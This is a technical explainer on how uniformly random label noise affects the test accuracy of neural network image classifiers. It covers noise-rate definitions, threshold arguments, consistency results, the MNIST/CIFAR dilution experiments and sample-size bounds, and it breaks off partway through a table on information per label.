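# Training neural network classifiers on randomly wrong labels: noise level, accuracy and model capacity

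## What it means to corrupt labels uniformly at random

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning system's training examples. Uniform label noise, the simplest form, replaces labels with ones drawn at random, with every class equally likely regardless of the example's content. Researchers deliberately add this noise to datasets whose labels they trust, train a neural network on the result, and measure how well it classifies new examples.

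*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that standard image networks can fit a training set in which every label is random, which is possible only by memorisation. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), a network trained on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one still classified 91% of new digits correctly. So a network that can memorise random labels may still classify new inputs correctly, depending on the noise level, the amount of data, the length of training and the size of the network.

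### Classifiers, training and accuracy

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of K classes. A neural network does this by computing one score per class from the pixel values and a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

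Training adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For each training example, this loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. The loss is about 0.1 when q is 0.9 and rises to 4.6 when q is 0.01. Each step of gradient descent computes how the average loss over a small batch of examples would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and training usually runs for many epochs. The procedure treats right and wrong labels the same way. An image of a 3 with the label 8 pushes the weights towards giving 8 a higher probability for that image, just as an image of an 8 would.

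Gradient descent lowers the loss, but people judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of examples on which the top choice matches the label, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* explains. Accuracy does not measure confidence, so with ten classes, a network that always gives the right class a probability of 0.11 and every other class slightly less than 0.1 is 100% accurate. Clean test accuracy, which is accuracy on new examples with correct labels, matters most in noise experiments. High accuracy on the noisy training labels may be a bad sign, since the network can only reach it by reproducing the errors.

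A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space with 784 coordinates. A trained classifier divides this space into decision regions, one for each class, separated by decision boundaries. On the boundary between 4 and 9, the network gives the two digits equal probability. A wrong label in the training data can shift a boundary out of place near that example, and how far the distortion spreads may depend on the size of the network.

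Most of the experiments use two small image datasets, both with K = 10, so guessing gives about 10% accuracy. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and no writer contributed to both sets. MNIST is easy by modern standards. The results in LeCun, Cortes and Burges's *The MNIST Database* range from 12% test error for a plain linear classifier to under 1% for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. CIFAR-10 is harder, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

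Even the "clean" labels contain a few errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious test labels and had people check them. They confirmed 15 errors among the 10,000 MNIST test images (0.15%) and 54 among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images (0.54%). These rates are too small to affect any result in which noise lowers accuracy by several points.

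Capacity is how many arbitrary pairs of input and label a model can fit under its training procedure. Random labels are a natural way to test it, because no rule connects them to the images. When Zhang and colleagues gave all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images random labels, a version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on those labels and 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can represent any labelling of n examples with d coordinates each. What a network memorises depends on its training procedure as well as its parameter count. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, fitted the random labels almost perfectly without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but failed to converge with it.

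### Why researchers use uniform noise

With uniform noise, an experimenter can set the noise rate exactly and use the original labels to check which training examples are wrong and what the network predicts for each. Uniform noise also isolates the effect of wrong labels. Given an image's true class, the noisy label carries no further information about the image, so the errors contain no pattern that a network could learn. Human labelling errors usually do follow a pattern, with some confusions much more common than others.

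Researchers use uniform noise knowing that it is unrealistic. *A Study on the Impact of Data Augmentation* (2022) describes it as unlikely to match real labelling, but still the main baseline for experiments. Northcutt and colleagues point to the reason. Datasets with natural errors in the training set tend to have them in the test set too, so measuring accuracy against trustworthy labels generally requires starting from a clean dataset and adding artificial noise.

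### Three ways to state the noise level

Papers describe the amount of uniform noise with three different numbers, and the same figure can mean quite different things.

The corruption rate ρ is the fraction of training labels that are wrong. An experimenter can produce it directly by picking a fraction ρ of the examples and giving each a new label drawn from the K − 1 incorrect classes.

The resampling rate p is the fraction of labels redrawn uniformly at random from all K classes. Some redraws give the correct label by chance, so the fraction of wrong labels is less than p. Zhang and colleagues corrupted labels this way.

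Rolnick and colleagues used the dilution ratio α, which is the number of randomly labelled examples added for each correctly labelled one. Their random labels were again drawn from all K classes.

The conversions take a few lines. Under resampling, a label escapes the redraw with probability 1 − p, and a redrawn label lands on any particular class with probability p/K. The correct label therefore appears with probability 1 − p + p/K, and each wrong label with probability p/K. Adding up the K − 1 wrong labels gives

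ρ = p(K − 1)/K.

In a diluted dataset, α of every 1 + α examples have random labels, so

p = α/(1 + α).

The last quantity is the label margin ε, which is how much more probable the correct label is than any single wrong one. Subtracting p/K from the probability of the correct label leaves

ε = 1 − p = 1/(1 + α).

Rolnick and colleagues call ε the likelihood "over chance" that a label is correct. Strictly, the probability of a correct label exceeds the chance rate 1/K by a little less than ε, namely ε(K − 1)/K, and exceeds the probability of each wrong label by exactly ε.

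For ten classes the numbers work out as follows.

| Random examples per clean one (α) | Labels redrawn (p) | Labels wrong (ρ) | Share with the correct label | Share with each wrong label | Margin (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.29 | 0.222 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.022 | 0.778 |
| 0.8 | 0.444 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.044 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.067 | 0.333 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
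| 10 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.882 | 0.118 | 0.098 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.891 | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| no clean examples | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

When α = 100, a group of 101 examples of the digit 3 contains one with its correct label and 100 with random labels. On average, the random draws assign each digit 10 times, so the label 3 appears 11 times in total, one more than any other label. The other 90 labels are wrong, so ρ is about 0.89.

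The table also shows that ρ is a poor measure of difficulty near the top of its range. When α increases from 8 to 100, ρ increases only from 0.80 to 0.89, while the margin shrinks elevenfold.

Inconsistent terms and notation make noise rates harder to compare across papers. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) names the two drawing rules "symm-inc", when the true label can be drawn again, and "symm-exc", when it cannot, but many papers report only a percentage of "symmetric noise". With ten classes, a reported rate of 80% could mean that 80% of the labels are wrong and the margin is 0.11, or that 72% are wrong and the margin is 0.2, nearly twice as large. Symbols also vary. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) writes ρ for the fraction of labels redrawn from all classes, which is p in the notation above.

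At a nominal rate of 100%, the two rules produce different problems. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained the same network on MNIST both ways. They used a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, with about 670,000 parameters. Test accuracy was 10.1%, which is chance, when every label was redrawn from all ten digits, and 0.5% when every label was replaced by an incorrect digit. In the second dataset a 3 is never labeled 3, so the labels still carry information about the true class, unlike purely random labels, and the network learned to avoid the right answer. Redrawing from all K classes can never push ρ above (K − 1)/K, or 0.9 here. Only the rule that excludes the true class can exceed that limit, which makes the margin negative.

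### Shrinking the correct labels or diluting them

Two papers may report the same ρ for datasets that were built differently. In fixed-size corruption, the experimenter overwrites some of a dataset's labels. Each new wrong label replaces a correct one, so both the number and the proportion of correct labels fall. Zhang and colleagues used this method, as did Baygorrea and Gomes. In dilution, the experimenter keeps every correctly labelled example and adds randomly labelled ones, so only the proportion falls.

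On MNIST, dilution and fixed-size corruption can leave very different numbers of clean labels at the same noise level. At α = 50, dilution keeps all 60,000 correctly labelled images and adds 3 million randomly labelled ones. Fixed-size corruption to the same noise level, ρ = 0.88, leaves only about 1,200 of the 60,000 labels untouched, though some 5,900 more are correct by chance. Rolnick and colleagues varied the number of clean examples at several dilution ratios and found that their convolutional network needed about 10,000 to reach 90% test accuracy at α = 50. The diluted dataset has six times that many, and the fixed-size dataset has far fewer. At α = 10 the network needed only about 2,000, and a fixed-size MNIST at the matching noise level would still have some 5,500 untouched labels. Both designs would therefore probably pass 90% at α = 10, and their accuracies would diverge only at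 higher noise levels.

In this comparison, a fixed-size dataset of n examples counts as n(1 − p) clean examples diluted with noisy ones. That seems fair, although Rolnick and colleagues mostly diluted their data by repeating each image, once with its true label and α more times with random labels. In a fixed-size dataset, the wrongly labelled images are different from the correctly labelled ones. To check whether this matters, they took 2,500 clean MNIST examples and drew the noisy ones either from those same images or from the rest of MNIST. The results were essentially identical.

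They concluded that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones, which explains why the main accuracy figures from the two kinds of study differ so much. With fixed-size MNIST at ρ = 0.8, Baygorrea and Gomes got 86.3% test accuracy at the best epoch and 20.0% after 200 epochs. Rolnick and colleagues got 91% at the higher rate of 0.89. The gap can't be attributed to the design alone, because the networks and training procedures also differed. One epoch at α = 100 also covers 6.06 million examples instead of 60,000, which at the same batch size means 101 times as many weight updates.

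Diluting by repetition also prevents the complete memorisation that Zhang and colleagues observed. A classifier gives one top choice per image, so no classifier, however large, can match every label when an image appears 101 times with conflicting labels. In a fixed-size dataset, each image normally has one label, and a large enough network can fit every label, including the wrong ones.

The exact figures for diluted data are also somewhat uncertain. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2024), a partial reproduction published under the original paper's title, found the same trends on MNIST: accuracy fell as noise rose, and larger networks tended to lose less accuracy. But most of its networks scored below 60% at α = 50, where the original reported figures in the high 80s. The original was published without code and omitted details such as layer widths, which the reproduction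 had to guess. The two may also have handled early stopping differently.

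## Why the correct label stays learnable up to a threshold

Uniform noise makes the correct label rarer, but below a threshold noise level the correct label remains more common than any wrong one. Even at α = 100, it is still more common by one label in 101. With unlimited data, the best possible classifier therefore loses no accuracy below the threshold.

### The majority argument

For an input x, let π_k be the probability that its true class is k. For a clear image, one of these probabilities is close to 1. A sloppy digit might be a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4. A guess of class k is right with probability π_k, so the best guess is the class with the largest π_k. A classifier that makes the best guess for every input is Bayes-optimal, and no classifier can be more accurate.

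Now redraw the label with probability p. The label k then appears on x with probability

(1 − p)π_k + p/K = επ_k + (1 − ε)/K.

The noise multiplies every class's probability by the same ε and adds the same constant, so the order of the classes stays the same as long as ε is positive. At ρ = 0.8, the sloppy digit gets the label 4 with probability 0.156, the label 9 with probability 0.133 and each other label with probability 0.089, so the best guess is still 4.

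In terms of the corruption rate ρ, ε = 1 − ρK/(K − 1), which is positive when ρ is below (K − 1)/K. This noise threshold is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. For the 1,000 classes of the image dataset ImageNet it is 0.999, as Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. At the threshold, all labels are equally common and carry no information about the class. Above it, ε is negative and the true class is the least common label.

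The ideal classifier's accuracy therefore stays flat up to the threshold, then drops suddenly. Oyen and colleagues derive a smooth curve that falls to half its clean value at the threshold, but the curve is smooth because they approximate the operation of picking the largest probability. They trained a small network on artificial two-dimensional data with 100 training examples per class. Its clean test accuracy held up to a tipping point that depended on the number of classes, then fell steeply. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, saw the same pattern in two simulations. The turning point was at a noise level of 0.5 for a linear classifier on two-class data and 0.9 for a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST.

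Zhu and colleagues also proved a converse, that uniform noise is the only kind that leaves the best guess unchanged for every data distribution. If the noise favours some wrong class even slightly, there is a distribution in which the true best guess leads that class by less than the bias, so the noise reverses their order. The amount of noise can vary between inputs, as long as it stays below the threshold for every input.

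### Accuracy measured on noisy labels

The same arithmetic gives the accuracy that a classifier will appear to have when someone scores it against noisy labels. Suppose its clean accuracy is a, and its errors are independent of the noise. It can match a noisy label in two ways:

- It predicts the true class, with probability a, and the label is correct, with probability 1 − ρ.
- It predicts some wrong class, with probability 1 − a, and the noise happens to have produced that same class, with probability ρ/(K − 1).

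Adding the two gives

noisy accuracy = a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ/(K − 1) = εa + ρ/(K − 1).

Expected noisy accuracy is a linear function of clean accuracy a, with slope ε. Below the threshold the slope is positive, so ranking classifiers by expected noisy accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by clean accuracy. For ten classes, the formula gives these values.

| Clean accuracy (a) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
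|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 10% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 54.4% | 18.9% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 32.2% | 14.4% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At ρ = 0.8, noisy accuracy still ranks classifiers in the same order as clean accuracy, but a ten-point difference in clean accuracy shrinks to about one point in noisy accuracy. At ρ = 0.9 all classifiers get the same noisy accuracy, and at ρ = 1 the order reverses.

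The highest value in each column below the threshold is 1 − ρ. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that only a perfect classifier, when one exists, reaches this maximum, and that any classifier whose noisy accuracy approaches it must approach perfect clean accuracy. They measure noisy accuracy over the whole distribution of noisy examples. A network can score far higher on its own training set, where its predictions may depend on the particular wrong labels it was given, which violates the independence assumption. Training accuracy well above 1 − ρ is therefore a sign of memorisation.

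Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs provide a rough check of the formula. After five epochs at ρ = 0.8, their network predicted the true class for 82.8% of the wrongly labelled training images. With a = 0.828, the formula gives a noisy accuracy of 18.1%, and the network matched 20.0% of the training labels. The small excess probably means that individual labels had already begun to influence the predictions. After 200 epochs the network matched 96.3% of the labels, which requires memorisation.

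### Training on softened labels

Networks minimise cross-entropy, so the result for accuracy does not automatically carry over to training. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) shows that it does carry over when the loss, summed over all K possible labels, is the same constant for every prediction. Under uniform noise, the expected value of such a loss is a constant plus ε times its clean value, so below the threshold the same classifier minimises both the noisy and the clean loss. Counting errors satisfies this condition, since each prediction is wrong for exactly K − 1 of the K labels. Cross-entropy does not, because the sum of −log q_k over the classes grows without bound as the probability q_k that the network gives any class approaches zero.

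With noisy labels, cross-entropy penalizes confident predictions even when they are correct. At α = 100, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.91 and each other class 0.01 has an expected loss of 4.11. A network that gives every class 0.1 is useless as a classifier but has a lower expected loss, 2.30. On clean labels, the first network would have the lower loss.

What saves the majority argument is the location of the minimum. For an image whose true class is c, the expected loss over the random label is

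−(1 − p) log q_c − (p/K) Σ log q_k,

where the sum runs over all K classes. This is the ordinary cross-entropy against a softened label, which puts 1 − p + p/K on the true class and p/K on each of the others. Cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the target probabilities, so a network free to output anything would learn to give the true class 0.109 and every other class 0.099 at α = 100. That network is hardly confident at all, yet its top choice is always right. The guarantee needs a model flexible enough to output those probabilities for every input.

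Rolnick and colleagues derived this formula for the noisy loss, with p = α/(1 + α), by imagining a batch so large that its random labels appear in exactly their expected proportions. The formula also has the form of label smoothing, so uniform noise amounts, on average, to label smoothing with weight p. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) defines this common training technique as mixing each given label with a uniform one.

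If the right answer still minimizes the expected loss, as the derivation implies, a network trained on that loss itself should not lose accuracy as α grows. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a two-layer convolutional network. They trained it on only the clean images and replaced the usual loss with the noisy loss, which simulates random labels in infinite batches. Accuracy did not fall as α rose. It did fall when the same network trained on actual random labels, and the drop was larger with smaller batches.

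In this experiment, the damage came from the random draws of labels rather than from the average effect of the noise. A finite batch contains some wrong labels more often than others by chance. These chance differences affect each update, as does the correct label's small systematic lead. At α = 100, that lead is so small that even the best possible predictions lower the expected loss by only about 0.0004 compared with giving every class a probability of 0.1.

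Rolnick and colleagues explain the flat accuracy by saying that a higher α shrinks the gradient of the loss without changing its direction. A short calculation shows when this holds. Write e for the vector with 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere, u for the vector with 1/K everywhere, and q for the network's probabilities. The gradient of the noisy loss with respect to the network's scores is

ε(q − e) + (1 − ε)(q − u).

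The first term is the clean gradient, scaled down by ε. The second pulls the predictions back towards uniform. Early in training q is usually close to u, so the second term is close to zero and their explanation is accurate. The second term grows as the network becomes more confident, and training stops when the two terms cancel, which happens when the predictions match the softened label. The second term limits the network's confidence but doesn't favour any wrong class.

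An earlier method, *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016), reduced overfitting by deliberately replacing some labels at random in every training iteration. Because the labels change each time, the network trains on something like the softened label on average and has no fixed wrong label to memorise. In an ordinary noisy dataset, by contrast, a mislabelled image keeps the same wrong label in every epoch.

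### The theorem for neural networks and what it assumes

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turned the majority argument into a theorem about trained classifiers. Its assumptions are these:

- The n training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The noise is uniform, with ρ below (K − 1)/K.
- The learning method produces an estimate of the noisy-label probabilities for each input, and the classifier picks the class with the largest estimate.
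- The estimates are consistent: the expected total gap between the estimated and the true noisy-label probabilities, averaged over inputs, shrinks to zero as n goes to infinity.

Under these assumptions, the classifier's error on clean labels approaches the Bayes-optimal error as n grows, even if ρ is unknown and training does not correct for it. This is because a consistent classifier's predicted probabilities converge to the noisy-label probabilities, and by the majority argument, the most probable noisy label is also the most probable clean label.

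The argument therefore depends mainly on consistency, which not every way of training a network has. For networks with fewer parameters than training examples, Priebe and colleagues rely on older consistency results. For larger networks they cite *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate* (Drews and Kohler, 2022), which proves that a network with far more parameters than examples can also be consistent. The proof is for regression, where the network predicts a number, and for a special architecture made of many small networks in parallel. It also requires a suitable random initialisation, a small step size, and a number of gradient steps only slightly larger than one divided by the step size. The last condition limits the amount of training, so the result does not guarantee consistency for a network trained until it fits every label.

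Experiments suggest that such networks are often inconsistent. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) trained a large residual network until it fitted every label on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles, with varying amounts of label noise. Noise raised the test error, and the extra error appeared to level off above zero as they enlarged the training set. They also trained a multilayer perceptron on a two-class version of MNIST. Its error approached the optimum as the data grew when they trained it for a single epoch, but not when they trained the same architecture until it fitted every label.

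The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training example, shows how more data can fail to help. With unlimited data and clearly separated classes, the nearest example almost always belongs to the right class, but its label is still wrong with probability ρ. Clean accuracy therefore settles at 1 − ρ, which is 20% at ρ = 0.8, even though that noise level is far below the threshold. Adding examples brings the neighbour closer but doesn't make its label more reliable, and the rule uses only that one label, while the majority argument needs many.

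A classifier that fits the wrong labels can still be consistent. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) compares the nearest-neighbour rule with an artificial learner that returns the memorised label for any training input but takes a majority vote among related examples for a new one. Both store the same noisy labels, but the majority learner's error exceeded the optimum by 0.001 and the nearest-neighbour rule's by about 0.12. The error of real networks may likewise be close to the optimum or well above it. According to *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (2022), a network of infinite width and depth can behave as a majority vote, as the nearest-neighbour rule or as an optimal classifier, depending on its activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input.

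Priebe and colleagues note that consistency is sufficient but not necessary, since some decision trees tolerate noise up to the threshold without it. Their experiments did not enforce consistency. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 3 epochs and on CIFAR-10 for 10, and accuracy fell only slowly until ρ reached 0.9. This supports the threshold for briefly trained networks, but it is weak evidence about interpolation because the short training probably left little time for memorising.

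### Why a limit gives no guarantee for a finite dataset

Even where consistency holds, the theorem only describes what happens as n goes to infinity. It gives no convergence rate, so it cannot show whether 60,000 or even 60 million examples are enough at ρ = 0.8. Each training image also usually appears once, with one label, so no single image has a majority label. The network has to pool labels across similar images, and how well it does so depends on the architecture, the training and the number of examples.

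Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task that has eight possible inputs, two classes and a quarter of the labels wrong. With four training examples, some inputs have no label. With eight examples, one per input, the classifier with the best training accuracy copies every label and reaches 75% clean accuracy. With 32 examples, four per input, it can no longer match every label. It follows the majority at each input, scores 75% on the training labels and is right on all eight inputs.

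The last case is a lucky draw. Suppose the noise rate is 0.25, only half the threshold, and every input gets exactly four labels. The correct label then has a clear majority at any one input with probability 0.74, but it has one at all eight inputs in only about 9% of datasets. In the rest, at least one input has a tie or a wrong majority. The majority argument shows only that ties and wrong majorities become rare as the number of labels per input grows.

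### When every label is wrong

The margin explains why Baygorrea and Gomes got 10.1% test accuracy from fully redrawn labels but only 0.5% from always-wrong ones. With redrawn labels, ε = 0, so no method can beat chance. They got 10.1% again when they shuffled the existing labels among the images, which also breaks the link between image and label.

When every label is wrong, ρ = 1 and ε = −1/9. A classifier that picks the most common label then never picks the true class, so its ideal accuracy is 0%. The network came close to this, and it scored 1.6% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Each label means "not this class", and the network learned this well enough to apply it to new images.

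Copying the labels of similar training images can't account for much of the below-chance test accuracy early in training. A network that only copied those labels would also score near zero, since none of them is ever correct. But Baygorrea and Gomes found test accuracy below chance from the first epoch onwards. At that first epoch, the network matched 12.1% of its wrong training labels, against 11.2% expected without any memorisation.

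Labels that are always wrong can be more informative than labels that are sometimes right. The margin is +1/9 at ρ = 0.8 and −1/9 at ρ = 1, but Baygorrea and Gomes calculate that a label carries 0.020 of the information in a perfect label at ρ = 0.8 and 0.046 at ρ = 1. Ruling out one class with certainty gives more information about the true class than weak evidence in favour of one. On the same scale, the network's test predictions carried 0.040 when the labels were always wrong and 0.002 when they were redrawn or shuffled.

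Someone who knew that all the labels were wrong could choose the class with the lowest predicted probability. Lin and Lin (2022), in *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates*, proved that a simple decoding step turns accurate probability estimates for such "not this class" labels into a good classifier. Uniform corruption therefore destroys all the information in the labels only at the threshold, (K − 1)/K. Above it, the labels still identify the true class in principle, but ordinary training favours the wrong answers.

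## How much more data random labels require

Unlimited data is enough to recover the correct label at any noise level below the threshold. The number of labels a network needs depends on the label margin ε, and when noise is heavy, it roughly quadruples each time ε halves. This rule follows from a short calculation, and a 1988 theorem gives the same dependence on the margin for two classes. The available experiments are roughly consistent with the rule.

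### The 2017 dilution experiments

In their dilution experiments, Rolnick and colleagues raised α as high as 100 on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | α | Share of correct labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4-layer convolutional network | 100 | 10.9% | 91% |
| MNIST | Perceptron | 100 | 10.9% | about 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 101-layer residual network | 10 | 18.2% | 85% |
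| ImageNet | 18-layer residual network | 5 | 16.8% | 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct when the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Random guessing would score 0.5% on that measure, compared with 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, accuracy fell fastest with rising noise for the perceptron, which has no hidden layers and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixels. Multilayer perceptrons with one, two or four hidden layers declined more slowly, and the convolutional network held up best. On CIFAR-10, the residual network, which has shortcut connections that skip over layers, lost less accuracy than convolutional networks with four and six layers. Rolnick and colleagues observed that larger networks tend to be more robust, but their networks differed in design as well as size, so the comparison can't separate the effects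 of size and design.

They also tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. At every noise level, they trained separate networks at four rates between 0.01 and 0.5 and kept the best result. Using a single rate for all noise levels would probably have made the decline look steeper.

Repeating the clean images as noisy examples made no difference to accuracy, but using other kinds of image did. Rolnick and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and took the randomly labelled images from other sources. Images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, reduced accuracy only about half as much as randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images did, and white noise didn't reduce it. Random labels seem to do most harm on images that resemble the ones the network has to classify, where they compete with the correct labels of similar images.

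The 2024 reproduction of Rolnick and colleagues' experiments got lower accuracy on MNIST. Its convolutional network fell below 90% by α = 50, while the original still scored 91% at α = 100. The reproduction tested only α = 0, 25 and 50, without repeated runs.

The printed code also has problems. It doesn't reset the networks' weights between runs, so the noisy runs began with networks already trained on clean data, which would tend to raise their scores. However, the inequality in the line meant to save the best epoch is reversed, so the code does not reliably keep the best version of each network. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the original figures.

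### How many clean labels the network needed

With 10 random labels per clean label (α = 10), Rolnick and colleagues' convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, for a total of about 22,000 examples. At α = 50, it needed 10,000 clean labels, for a total of 510,000 examples.

Both requirements equal 200 clean labels per unit of α. Across more noise levels and several target accuracies, Rolnick and colleagues described the clean data required as growing slightly faster than linearly with α. At each noise level, accuracy rose steeply up to a critical amount of data and then levelled off. Given enough data, the networks reached similar accuracy at every noise level. An 18-layer residual network showed a similar pattern on ImageNet.

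### A voting calculation

Suppose some training images look so alike that the network has to give them all the same class, and it picks the most common of their M labels. The question is how large M must be for the correct label to be the most common.

Compare the correct label with one particular rival. Each new label extends the correct label's lead by one with probability ε + (1 − ε)/K, cuts it by one with probability (1 − ε)/K, and otherwise leaves it alone. After M labels the average lead is Mε. Its standard deviation is s√M, where

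s² = ε + 2(1 − ε)/K − ε².

When ε is small, s² is close to 2/K and barely changes with the noise level. The average lead grows in proportion to M, while the random fluctuations grow only as √M. For the lead to be z standard deviations above zero, the vote needs

M = z²s²/ε².

The total number of labels therefore grows roughly as 1/ε², which is (1 + α)². Only one label in every 1 + α is guaranteed clean, so the number of clean labels grows roughly as 1 + α.

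From α = 10 to α = 50, (1 + α)² grows by a factor of 21.5, and the total number of labels the network needed grew by a factor of 23. The number of clean labels it needed was predicted to grow by a factor of 4.6 and grew by a factor of 5. Including the small change in s² lowers the two predictions to 17.5 and 3.8, so the agreement is good but not exact.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many labels each vote needs. If z = 2.3, a given rival class catches up with the correct one about 1.1% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the nine rivals catches up is below 10%. A vote then needs about 170 labels at α = 10, 3,000 at α = 50 and 11,000 at α = 100. Dividing the measured totals by these numbers gives about 130 votes at α = 10 and 170 at α = 50. It is as if the network had to decide the class of 100 to 200 groups of similar images, however noisy the labels were.

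This argument is only a sketch, because real images don't fall into separate groups and gradient descent doesn't count votes. The check also relies on two approximate figures from one network on one dataset.

The rule seems to underestimate the data needed at the highest noise level. At 200 clean labels per unit of α, 20,000 clean labels should be enough for 90% accuracy at α = 100, but Rolnick and colleagues had 60,000 and got 91%. Either the requirement grows faster at very high noise, or something other than the amount of data limited accuracy, plausibly the random variation between small training batches.

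### The classical result for two classes

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved a bound with the same dependence on the margin. Their setting has two classes, and each label flips independently with probability ρ < 1/2. The learner has a finite list of N rules, one of which is always right, and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, restates the theorem and its proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has a true error rate below τ if the number of examples m is at least

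2 ln(2N/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2ρ)²).

For two classes the label margin is 1 − 2ρ, so the noise enters as a factor of 1/ε².

The proof has three steps:

1. A rule with true error rate d disagrees with the noisy labels at an average rate of ρ + d(1 − 2ρ). The correct rule therefore disagrees at rate ρ, and any rule with an error of τ or more disagrees at a rate of at least ρ + τ(1 − 2ρ). Noise has shrunk the gap between them from τ to τ(1 − 2ρ).
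2. If the learner's estimate of every rule's disagreement rate is off by less than half this gap, no bad rule can look better than the correct one.
3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. For one rule, the chance of an error of half the gap or more is at most 2exp(−mτ²(1 − 2ρ)²/2). Requiring this to be at most δ/N, so that the chances for all N rules add up to no more than δ, and solving for m gives the bound.

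For a million rules, an error target of 10% and 95% confidence, the bound is about 9,700 examples at a noise rate of ρ = 0.2, 88,000 at ρ = 0.4 and 8.8 million at ρ = 0.49. Angluin and Laird write that noise increases the number of examples "but not to an infeasible number", which holds as long as ρ is not too close to one half. They also show that the learner doesn't need to know the noise rate in advance. It can find a safe upper limit by trying 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, and testing each guess on new examples.

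These sample sizes are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary. For clean labels, setting ρ = 0 in the noisy formula gives 3,500 examples, while an older bound in the same paper gives about 170 for the same target. Diochnos notes that Laird calculated a tighter bound, which grows as 1/τ instead of 1/τ².

The theorem is little help in estimating how many examples a large neural network needs. For an infinite set of rules, a measure of capacity replaces ln N, usually the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. If a network can fit any labelling of its training set, this dimension is at least as large as the training set, and the bound gives no guarantee.

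The bound also doesn't explain why the perceptron did so badly. A classifier with fewer possible rules should need fewer training examples, and an MNIST perceptron has only 7,850 adjustable numbers. One reason is that the theorem assumes a perfect rule is on the list, whereas a plain linear classifier gets about 12% of MNIST test digits wrong even with clean training labels. That error rate is too low to explain a fall to 40% accuracy, so the random label draws probably also disrupted the perceptron's training.

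### How much information a noisy label carries

A vote is only one way of using noisy labels, but information theory limits every method. If all K classes are equally common, a clean label carries ln K nats of information about the true class. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) For ten classes this is 2.30 nats. A noisy label carries

ln K + c ln c + (K − 1)w ln w,

where c = ε + (1 − ε)/K is the probability of the correct label and w = (1 − ε)/K is the probability of each wrong one. When ε is small compared with 1/K, this is approximately (K − 1)ε²/2. The margin is squared here too, so halving it cuts the information per label to about a quarter.

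For ten classes, the exact formula gives the values below. The last column repeats the voting calculation with z = 2.3.

| α | Labels wrong (ρ) | Nats per label | Noisy labels with the information of one clean label | Labels for one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.311 | 7.4 | 17 |
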